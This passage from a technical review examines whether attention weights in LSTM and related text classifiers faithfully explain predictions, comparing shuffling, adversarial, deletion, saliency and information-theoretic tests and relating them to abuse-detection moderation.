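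There is some evidence that they do. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, call the Kendall figures misleading for this reason and instead use Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores and so mostly on the large ones. With ordinary LSTMs, they found a mean correlation between attention and gradients of 0.71 on the film review sentences, 0.65 on the drug reaction tweets and 0.72 on the newsgroup posts, where τ had been about 0.1. Their LSTMs read the text in one direction only, so the networks are not quite the same, and the newsgroup correlation varied a lot between posts (standard deviation 0.28). Still, the contrast is large enough to make the correlation experiment the least convincing of the three that Jain and Wallace ran.

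### Shuffling and replacing the weights

The other two experiments change only the weights and leave the hidden states as they are. In one, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights among each text's words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the review with "waste" in it, the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference to the output. A heat map of such a text would make the decision appear to depend on one or two words.

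In the remaining experiment, an algorithm searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones for each text while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two sets have no weighted word in common. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on a single word.

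The diabetes data were an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. The weights hardly mattered for negative predictions. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops if these words don't get enough weight.

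The search is a severe test, but a success can be weaker evidence than it seems. It proves that other weights would have given the same output, but the network did not compute those weights and might never compute them. Jain and Wallace mention this limitation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter make it central to their reply.

The tolerance is also lenient when the network is very confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6 before the logistic function, and any score below −3.9 keeps the probability within 0.01 of that value. The new weights could therefore change the score considerably without counting as a change in the output. Some of the searches may have succeeded more because the predictions were confident than because the weights were unimportant.

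### How mixed hidden states make weights uninformative

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network is the cause, because it mixes information from different words into each hidden state.

The insult "you stupid clown" from the earlier worked example shows how much difference this can make. Its weights were 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. Suppose the LSTM has spread the evidence of abuse over the whole phrase, so that the three hidden states would contribute 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 to the output score if each had all the weight. Or suppose it has kept the words separate and all the evidence is at "stupid", so that the values are 0, 5 and 0. The table shows the effect of swapping the weights of "you" and "stupid" in each case.

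| Hidden states | you | stupid | clown | Probability, original weights | Probability, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| Separate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.965 | 0.611 |

The score is a weighted average of the three values. In the mixed case it must lie between 1.9 and 2.1, so the probability stays between 0.870 and 0.891 whatever the weights are. A search with a tolerance of 0.01 could put all the weight on "you", which would give a probability of 0.881 and a divergence from the original weights of 0.54, most of the way to the maximum. With separate hidden states, "stupid" would have to keep a weight between about 0.61 and 0.74 to satisfy the same tolerance.

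The word "stupid" may still be important in the mixed case. Deleting it from the tweet would change all three hidden states, and the classifier might no longer label the tweet abusive. The decision can depend entirely on one word even when the weights have almost no influence on the decision. Both heat maps would then be misleading, including the one that happens to highlight the right word.

The average encoder cannot mix the words in this way. With the attention weights held fixed, a word affects the output only through its own hidden state, and its weight scales that whole effect. The arithmetic therefore produces some agreement between weights and gradients, which helps explain the high figures in the last column of the earlier table.

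Mohankumar and colleagues checked whether LSTMs produce such similar hidden states. For each text, they computed the cosine between each hidden state and the average of all the hidden states. The mean cosine would be 1 if all the hidden states pointed in the same direction. Across their datasets it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, while vectors with random directions gave between 0.02 and 0.30. The drug reaction tweets had one of the two highest values, 0.77, compared with 0.24 for random vectors.

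They also trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar hidden states. The mean cosine similarity fell by at least 70% on every dataset, and shuffling the attention weights then changed the outputs much more. This is better evidence than the cosines alone that similar hidden states make the outputs less sensitive to shuffling.

However, hidden states that are similar overall can still differ in the direction that the final layer uses, and only differences in that direction affect the output. Similarity alone therefore cannot show whether the weights matter on a particular dataset. The mean cosine similarity was 0.61 on the diabetes data, higher than on the anemia data, yet diabetes is the task on which Jain and Wallace found that the weights mattered.

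Mixed hidden states may also explain some odd heat maps. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention in ordinary LSTMs. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may be summarising the whole context instead of representing their own words. A classifier that gives most of its weight to a full stop might be using a good summary of the preceding sentence, but the heat map would not help a moderator.

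### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the rest of the network, not whether a hidden state stands for its word.

They set a weight to zero, rescale the others to sum to 1, and run the final layer on the new text vector. Without the rescaling, the text vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Setting the weight of "stupid" to zero in the example leaves weights of 0.269 for "you" and 0.731 for "clown". The probability would fall from 0.885 to 0.873 with the mixed hidden states, and from 0.965 to 0.5 with the separate ones.

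They trained classifiers on questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten possible ratings. Some of the classifiers followed the design of Yang and colleagues, with a final layer of attention over sentences. Others had a single layer of attention over all the words. The encoder was either a recurrent network or a convolutional network that uses only a word's close neighbours, and some classifiers had no encoder. In each text they removed the highest attention weight and, in a separate test, a randomly chosen one, and noted whether the predicted label changed. The table shows how often the label changed in the classifiers with attention over words.

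| Dataset | Recurrent, highest weight | Recurrent, random weight | No encoder, highest weight | No encoder, random weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.6% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Amazon | 7.9% | 1.1% | 27.3% | 4.1% |
| Yelp | 8.3% | 0.6% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

The highest weight is clearly related to the prediction, since removing it changes the label far more often than removing a random one. But this is a weak test, because a random word in a text of a hundred or more words usually has a tiny weight. In the recurrent classifiers, the label did not change at least 85% of the time when the top-weighted word was removed.

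The results for attention over sentences are more striking because the texts have so few sentences. Amazon reviews, for example, average 4.3. Serrano and Smith report that removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the recurrent classifiers' label in only 9.2% to 14.4% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it in 1.8% to 5.4%.

Redundancy probably accounts for part of this, as in the earlier example of a tweet with two insults. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to reveal the topic.

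They therefore also removed weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking and two rankings based on gradients. These gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a change in each attention weight, not in each input word as in Jain and Wallace's gradient importance. The first gradient ranking uses the gradient alone, which in a two-class classifier like the one in the worked examples amounts to ranking the hidden states by the evidence they carry. The second multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, which gives each token's contribution to the score.

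Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals to change the label than a random order, but often took many more than ranking by gradient. In 10 of the 16 classifiers that had an encoder, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight usually took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

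A less-noticed result in their appendix is more favorable to attention. When they removed only the top-ranked item, using the attention ranking changed the label more often than using the gradient ranking in 14 of 24 classifiers. Ranking by the product of the two changed the label more often than ranking by attention in all 24. This makes sense because an attention heat map shows each token's weight but not the evidence in its hidden state. The heat map is informative but incomplete, and it becomes less complete further down the ranking.

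Serrano and Smith were also surprised by how many weights they had to remove to change the label. In the recurrent classifiers with attention over words, a few words usually have high weights and hundreds have tiny ones, but the label often changed only after they had removed a large share of the tiny ones too. In those texts, the decision did not depend only on the words with high weights. For several combinations of classifier and ranking, the median share of weights they had to remove was at or near 100%. An explanation that had to list hundreds of words would not help much, even if it ranked them perfectly.

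The comparison between encoders supports the account based on mixed hidden states. Labels changed much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better. But the word-level classifiers without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. A designer who wants attention weights to reflect how much each word matters may therefore have to accept lower accuracy.

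Researchers still use this test, and attention sometimes passes it. *CVTA* (2026) applies it to a network that forecasts several variables over time. Removing the three variables with the highest weights made the forecasts substantially and consistently worse, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), on detecting fake speech, reports that the same attention mechanism passed an intervention test in one setting (correlation 0.62) and failed it in another (correlation −0.28). The heat map was stable in both settings, so a developer could not have told the difference by looking at it. These results count against any general verdict that attention is or is not explanation, but they support testing a particular model's weights before relying on them.

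### Methods built to score words

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask what people want an explanation for. They find that the goal of papers on attention, stated or not, is usually to learn which input words mattered most to a prediction. The implied user is usually a developer who wants to understand the model and perhaps improve it, and who needs faithful explanations much more than plausible ones. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for this purpose, and Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason for the developer to use attention instead.

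They describe several methods. Occlusion removes each word in turn and records the change in the output, like the leave-one-out score. Gradient times input takes the dot product of a word's gradient and its vector. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a word, while the product estimates how much the word contributed. Integrated gradients is a refinement for very confident networks, in which gradients can be close to zero even for decisive words. It averages the gradients over many steps between a blank input and the real one.

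All these methods take account of the whole computation, from the words to the output. Attention weights describe a single step in the middle, after the encoder may already have mixed the words together. In the mixed version of "you stupid clown", gradient times input could trace evidence in the neighbouring hidden states back to "stupid", whereas attention weights don't show where the evidence in a hidden state came from.

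Convenience is also a weak argument for attention. Bastings and Filippova note that a developer can compute the gradient with one line of code, and that this requires only one backward pass through the network. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients. They also cite work in which researchers trained models to give little attention weight to words that the models still used.

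This argument is persuasive for the developer. Bastings and Filippova limit it to that user and goal, and accept that attention may be useful to others. A moderator who only wants to find the insult in a long comment might be satisfied with highlights that are usually in the right place, whether or not they are faithful.

The argument also depends on saliency methods that work, and Bastings and Filippova concede that some are unreliable. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) later tested several saliency methods. They planted artificial words in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and in two sets of film reviews, so that the planted words determined the label. They concluded that networks trained on the altered data relied on these words, because those networks classified almost every planted example correctly, while networks trained on the original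 data did no better than chance. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted words highest.

With an LSTM and one planted word in the toxicity data, gradient times input ranked that word first in every comment, while the size of the gradient, another common score, did so in only 37%. When two planted words determined the label only in combination, gradient times input ranked an average of 68% of the planted words in the top two places, and the best version of integrated gradients averaged 95%. With BERT, by contrast, the size of the gradient found the single planted word 99% of the time and gradient times input 41% of the time.

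So the advice to use saliency methods is incomplete unless it specifies the method and the model. Unfortunately, Bastings and colleagues did not include attention in this test. The planted words would have shown how often an LSTM's highest attention weight falls on a word that certainly determined the label.

### What carries over to abusive text

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Mohankumar and colleagues did not test attention on any dataset labelled for abuse. The nearest substitute is the set of drug reaction tweets, which average 20 tokens and mostly belong to the negative class. The relevant part of a tweet may be only a word or two. Jain and Wallace report that attention agreed better with the other measures on these tweets and on the diabetes data than elsewhere. They attribute both results to a few words that reliably indicate the positive class.

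Openly abusive posts may well behave like this, because a slur is a similarly reliable sign. If so, the weights should matter more in posts that the classifier flags, which are the ones a moderator has to review, than in posts that it passes, just as they mattered more for patients with diabetes than for those without. Abuse that is only implied, or spread across a sentence without any slur, is probably closer to the film reviews, where very different weights often gave the same output. But this extrapolates from medical records and tweets about drugs, and those tweets also had some of the most similar hidden states that Mohankumar and colleagues measured, which points the other way.

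The results also depend on the architecture. The low correlations that Jain and Wallace emphasise come from bidirectional LSTMs, and their experiments with the average encoder were much more favourable to attention. Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity of hidden states only in LSTMs. Serrano and Smith also found problems with convolutional encoders, though milder ones. None of them tested transformer self-attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the studies in this debate mostly concern encoder models used for classification, so evidence on current language models has to come from other work.

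However, most of the classifiers in which researchers claim attention highlights abuse are recurrent. The best one Chakrabarty and colleagues built is a stacked LSTM, which mixes information between words twice before computing attention weights.

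## The view that attention weights can explain under stated conditions

Wiegreffe and Pinter share Jain and Wallace's worry that people misread attention weights. But they argue that the experiments with shuffled and substituted weights don't show that the weights are useless as explanations. They think whether the weights explain a decision depends on the task, the model and the kind of explanation wanted, so researchers have to test each case. Others have since proposed conditions under which the weights should be informative, and some have redesigned classifiers to meet them.

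### Two objections to swapping the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace never showed a model that gives the alternative explanations. The attention mechanism is trained together with the rest of the network, and the resulting formula must work for every text. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, and possibly no single formula would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that, in two-class tasks, the search for alternative weights could hardly fail. An average film review in the data has 179 weights, which the network reduces to a single number, and very many combinations of weights give nearly the same number.

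Their other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". They argue that attention offers one explanation of a decision, so finding a second doesn't refute the first. This is right for a post with two insults, but less convincing for the film review in which the substituted weights favoured "was", because nobody would accept "was" as another reason to call a review negative. Dismissing that heat map requires the objection about trained weights.

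Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing, though Mohankumar and colleagues later found much better agreement with a different correlation measure.

### Whether the task needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, using Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets. They left out the drug reaction tweets, the dataset most like abusive posts, because some were no longer available.

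In the first test, they retrained each network with uniform attention. The table gives F1 on the positive class.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
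| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They drop the two news datasets from their later tests but keep SST as a borderline case. On this view, some of Jain and Wallace's evidence came from tasks where there was little reason to expect the weights to explain the model's decisions.

The slogan goes a little too far, because a network trained with uniform weights learns different hidden states. Its success shows that the task doesn't require learned attention, but a network trained with attention may still depend on it. Vashishth and colleagues measured both effects. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points when the network was trained with uniform weights, and by 6.3 points when uniform weights replaced the learned ones only after training. On Yelp reviews, the drops were 0.5 and 6.3 points. The networks trained with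 attention did use their weights, even though those trained with uniform weights were nearly as accurate.

### Retraining and the trained adversary

Jain and Wallace reported how far their substituted weights lay from the originals, but not how much weights normally vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this variation by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On SST the weights changed surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable. This doesn't make the heat maps for that class reliable, however. If the weights depend on the random start while the predictions stay similar, part of what a doctor sees in one of these maps is due to chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar point in the slides for their talk,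 which list resistance to manipulation as a condition for faithful attention.

Their most demanding test answers their own first objection. Instead of searching for new weights text by text, they trained a whole second network, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while computing different weights. In a two-class task, training minimises

|p′ − p| − λ · KL(α′ ‖ α)

where p and α are the original network's probability and attention weights, and p′ and α′ are the adversary's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of weights is from another, and λ sets how much the adversary gains from moving away. A single set of trained parameters now has to work for every text. The table shows the results for λ = 0.001, with the same divergence measure that Jain and Wallace used (maximum about 0.69).

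| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Mean change in probability | Mean divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

Moving the weights this far lowered F1 a lot on the diabetes data, but on IMDb F1 did not drop and the probabilities barely changed. Even with λ = 0, where training did not reward changing the weights, the adversary's probabilities differed from the original model's by 0.011 on average.

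Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but say that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search exaggerated how easy it is. For example, in a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several words. The search did exaggerate, but the trained adversary is a fairer version of the experiment, and its results on three of the four datasets still largely support Jain and Wallace.

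Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the adversary test and came to distrust it. An adversary that must copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers tends to use the same patterns in the data, which limits how much its attention weights can differ from the original's. A large divergence between the two sets of weights also doesn't show whether the new weights are a second good explanation or a bad one.

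### Reusing the weights in a network without context

The remaining test relates to that last problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a simple network that processes each word separately and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere, which they call guides. Weights that pick out informative words should help even a network without access to context. The table below gives F1 for four sources of weights, including the adversaries from the table above.

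| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outscored the LSTM that used uniform weights.

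The adversary's weights did badly, except on the anemia data. On IMDb they gave 0.700, well below uniform weights, although the adversary itself had scored 0.905 with them. On SST they gave 0.592, below the 0.67 that a program would have scored by calling every sentence positive. The adversary's LSTM had presumably moved the evidence into the hidden states with the largest weights, although the words at those positions meant little by themselves.

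Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia exception to the dataset. Most of its patients are positive cases, and a handful of words tends to identify them, so good weights are hard to replace. The adversary's weights stayed closer to the original weights on this dataset than on the others, so they remained useful.

This is the paper's best evidence for attention. It shows that ordinary training puts weight on words that are informative about the label, and that an arbitrary set of weights with the same output does not. That could help a moderator find the relevant part of a comment. But the test uses a second network, so it can't establish that the LSTM's own decision depended on those words. The borrowed weights also partly reflect context, because the LSTM processed the whole text before computing them. That may be why they work better than the weights the simple network learns itself.

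Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose conclusion is more cautious than their title, argue that having several explanations is not a problem if explanations need only be plausible. The right test of plausibility, they say, is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. But they accept that the adversarial models should worry anyone who needs explanations to be faithful and hopes to read "one true, faithful interpretation" from the weights.

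### Tasks with two texts

Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text is only a gate. They propose that the weights should be meaningful in tasks where the network computes them from two things, such as a question and a passage. They tested this by replacing the weights in networks that read pairs of texts.

Training with uniform attention weights lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9% on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across the six datasets of text pairs, it lowered scores by 27 to 50 points, compared with about half a point on average for single texts.

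They also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, the annotators judged 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. The tasks were IMDb and bAbI, a set of very short stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?".

| Task and weights | Top words relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
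| IMDb, original | 84% | 91% |
| IMDb, shuffled | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 22% | 24% |

The original weights looked sensible in both tasks, but the answers depended on them only in bAbI. A person could not have told from the IMDb heat maps that the decisions would stay the same under almost any weights. In one review that called a film great and said it was "too bad" it wasn't on home video, the words with the highest weights were "great", "too" and "bad", which suggest opposite sentiments.

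Accuracy collapses on pairs of texts partly because of how the network is built. In the basic network that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the final layer receives a weighted sum of one text's hidden states, and the other text affects the output only through the weights. Uniform weights therefore remove all information about the other text. The resulting accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment shows that the weights matter in these networks, which is necessary for a faithful explanation, but it doesn't show that each weight applies to the word it is displayed above.

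An ordinary abuse classifier does not meet this condition because it reads only one post. A classifier could meet it by judging a reply with the original post as the query.

### Keeping hidden states close to their words

If mixed hidden states are the problem, a designer can try to unmix them. Tutek and Šnajder argue that nothing in the training of a classifier encourages a hidden state to retain its own word. The network earns its reward from the label alone, so it can overwrite "clown" with a summary of the sentence. They tried several remedies. The simplest adds the word's vector to its hidden state or attaches it at the end. Another, which they call tying, adds a penalty during training:

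(δ/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

Here eₜ is the vector of word t before the LSTM reads it, hₜ is the hidden state, T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The last remedy trains the network on a second task, predicting words that the researchers have masked.

They then shuffled the weights of the trained networks. The table shows F1 (out of 100) for additive attention, averaged over five runs.

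| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss from shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying cost about a point of F1 at most and made the predictions depend far more on the weights.

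Tutek and Šnajder showed why by passing each hidden state through the final layer alone, as if it had all the attention weight, and recording the probability given to the correct label. In the ordinary network for AG News, this probability averaged 0.887 across words, so almost any word would have produced the decision alone. This is the mixed case of "you stupid clown" in a real network. With tying, the average fell to 0.615, closer to the neutral 0.5, so fewer words could produce a confident decision alone.

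Their preliminary results for stacked LSTMs are relevant to abuse detection because Chakrabarty and colleagues' best classifier is a stacked LSTM. With two layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary network's score by only 1.2 points on SST and 3.8 on IMDb. With three layers, the drops were 0.7 and 1.4. Tying increased the two-layer drops to 14.5 and 41.1. If abuse data behave similarly, the stacking that improved Chakrabarty and colleagues' scores also made their heat maps less trustworthy.

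Mohankumar and colleagues penalized similar hidden states, but their penalty doesn't tie a hidden state to its own word, so a distinctive state could still describe a neighboring word. Their word-level checks suggest that this usually didn't happen. On the drug reaction tweets, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.80 with the penalty. They also trained a second network to select a few words that were enough for the classifier's prediction. Those words received 28% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 76% in the modified one, though the selection for the modified LSTM was also somewhat longer.

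The modified LSTM was as accurate on these tweets as the ordinary one (87.0%), while a network without any context reached 80.6%. So a designer can get more informative weights without giving up context, contrary to what Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders suggested. On other datasets, the modification lowered accuracy by 1.8 points (SST) and 4.9 points (questions about news articles). On SNLI, it lowered the weights' correlation with gradients from 0.58 to 0.51.

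Fifteen computer science graduates also compared heat maps from the original and modified networks on 200 examples from each of four datasets. The majority preferred the modified network's map for 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 62.2% of SNLI pairs. The share of attention on punctuation in the Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. These are gains in plausibility, and without the other results they would be weak evidence that the weights explain the network's decisions.

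Tutek and Šnajder say that their method is not foolproof. Their definition of faithfulness is also questionable, because they expect faithful weights to fall on the words a human reader would consider relevant. That is closer to plausibility, and it would count a highlight on "liberals" as a mistake even if the classifier did rely on that word.

### Measuring the information in hidden states

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ask whether the hidden states with the highest attention weights contain the most information about the output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and use neither human judgement nor gradients.

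They ranked the hidden states of each text by attention weight, then grouped those of the same rank across the test texts. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information between hidden states and outputs. To make this calculation possible, they sorted the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters and the outputs of two-class networks into five. They then compared the order of the mutual information values with the order of the weights, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts errors near the top more heavily.

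τ averaged 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention across all datasets and encoders. Bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention reached 0.92. A third mechanism, from the comment moderation classifier of Pavlopoulos and colleagues, averaged 0.74. It replaces the single tanh layer with several layers.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether attention finds the informative hidden states or the LSTM moves information to the states with high weights. τ stayed the same or rose when they froze the hidden states and trained only the attention mechanism, but it fell on every dataset, by as much as 1.70, when they froze the attention scores and trained everything else. This indicates that the attention mechanism finds the informative states.

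A τ of 0.92 does not refute Jain and Wallace, because it describes ranks across a whole test set and can be high even if the top hidden state is the wrong one in many individual texts. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they connect the output to hidden states, not to words, which leaves the problem of mixing unsolved.

Another limit is that passing doesn't identify the right set of weights. When they trained adversaries by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. They take the small drop as a sign that attention is robust, but it also means that two very different sets of weights can both pass.

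They found that the ranking becomes unreliable when the weights are nearly equal. A version of softmax that spreads the weights further apart improved τ or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 models. A moderator should therefore ignore small differences in shading.

### Attention over sentences in legal cases

Researchers still cite Wiegreffe and Pinter to justify explanations from attention. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a network that predicts which laws apply to a court case from its facts. For each law, the network uses three heads to compute separate attention weights over the sentences, and it presents each head's top sentence as the explanation. They acknowledge the dispute over attention as explanation and defend their explanations with deletion tests.

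For Indian criminal cases, removing the highlighted sentences (at most three) eliminated 43.0% of the network's predictions, while keeping only those sentences preserved 70.9%. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, removing the highlighted sentences eliminated 12.2% of predictions, and keeping only those sentences preserved 90.2%. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the European cases are long and repetitive, so other sentences can replace the missing ones.

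The design helps because the network encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains nothing from its neighbours. But the design meets Vashishth and colleagues' condition less well than it seems to. The text of the law supplies the query, and for any one law that text is the same in every case, so the query is constant.

Pawar and colleagues report no control test with randomly chosen sentences. The Indian cases in the test set average 57 sentences, so removing three at random would probably not overturn 43% of the predictions, but case lengths vary greatly, and some may have only a few sentences. The 90.2% is harder to judge because, with only ten possible articles, even random sentences might often be enough. Using the weights after a test of this kind is sounder than using them on trust, and adding a random baseline would have taken little extra work.

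### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is over whether an explanation must be unique, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so two very different heat maps for one decision discredit the method. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them, and the second is hard to believe, since two moderators can delete the same posts for different reasons. If two networks can as well, the adversary on IMDb may simply be a different classifier, and its existence is little evidence of whether the original's weights are faithful to the original model.

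Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, reject judging attention by its correlation with importance scores. They compared five importance methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer, and found that they mostly disagreed with each other too. On IMDb, the mean Kendall's τ was 0.11 between integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one text. Only methods that derive from one another agreed moderately, with τ between 0.39 and 0.60. Other correlation measures gave similar results, so noise among the unimportant words probably does not explain the disagreement.

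Agreement with one such score, whether high or low, is therefore only weak evidence about whether attention explains a decision. Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness. A better test uses data in which the researchers know which words matter. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) did this for attention on a modified dataset. In most training runs, the weights on the words that determined the label at best stood out from those of neighbouring words, and the weights varied more elsewhere in the text. The paper concludes that attention can hardly be used to show which words a model relied on. This result is stronger evidence than any of the correlations, although it may not carry over to natural text.

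Tutek and Šnajder contrast two positions from the wider literature on how much agreement is enough. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of unexplained models in high-stakes decisions, holds that even a small share of false explanations makes the rest untrustworthy. Zachary Lipton is more willing to accept errors if people would make mistakes on the same examples.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a strict standard of faithfulness is unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose information, and someone will always find an input on which it fails. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary between models, tasks and inputs. The evidence fits this proposal better than it fits a general claim that attention is or is not explanation, since the same mechanism did much better on the diabetes data than on SST. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable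 AI a Myth?*, likewise finds that the conflicting evaluations leave attention without a guarantee that holds for every task.

How closely attention weights must match what drove a classifier's decision depends on who is using them. A developer checking whether the classifier treats a word such as "liberals" as a sign of abuse can tolerate some misleading heat maps, because the pattern will show up across hundreds of tweets. A user appealing the removal of one post has only one heat map, and a good average on a test set doesn't establish that it is right. Running the classifier again on that post without the highlighted words would give more relevant evidence.

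## How much accuracy attention adds over simpler ways of combining words

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared one kind of attention with another, so their scores don't measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose without attention. To measure that loss, researchers have to replace the weighted sum with something else, and the size of the loss depends mostly on the replacement. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) tried a wide range of replacements on abusive text.

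### Seven networks on the same comments

One dataset contained about 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports portal, labelled by whether moderators had accepted or rejected them. About a third were rejected. The moderators were sometimes told to be stricter, for example during violent events, so the labels partly reflect circumstances that a classifier can't detect from the text. The other two datasets came from Wikipedia's discussion pages: about 115,000 comments labelled for personal attacks (12% were attacks) and about 160,000 labelled for toxicity (10% were toxic).

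The main network is a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and reads each comment from left to right. A small four-layer network computes its attention scores, whereas Yang and colleagues in effect used two layers. In the controls, Pavlopoulos and colleagues replaced the attention, the GRU or both. Some versions compute the attention scores from the word vectors alone, without context. The table shows AUC on the test comments, multiplied by 100. The last two columns show results on the same Greek test set after training on 100,000 comments and on 1.45 million.

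| Encoder | How the network combines the tokens | Attacks | Toxicity | Gazzetta, small | Gazzetta, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Attention, scores from hidden states | 97.68 | 98.38 | 76.15 | 79.58 |
| GRU | Attention, scores from word vectors | 97.31 | 98.28 | 75.90 | 79.56 |
| GRU | Last hidden state only | 97.71 | 98.42 | 75.10 | 79.41 |
| GRU | Uniform attention | 92.85 | 95.04 | 74.01 | 77.76 |
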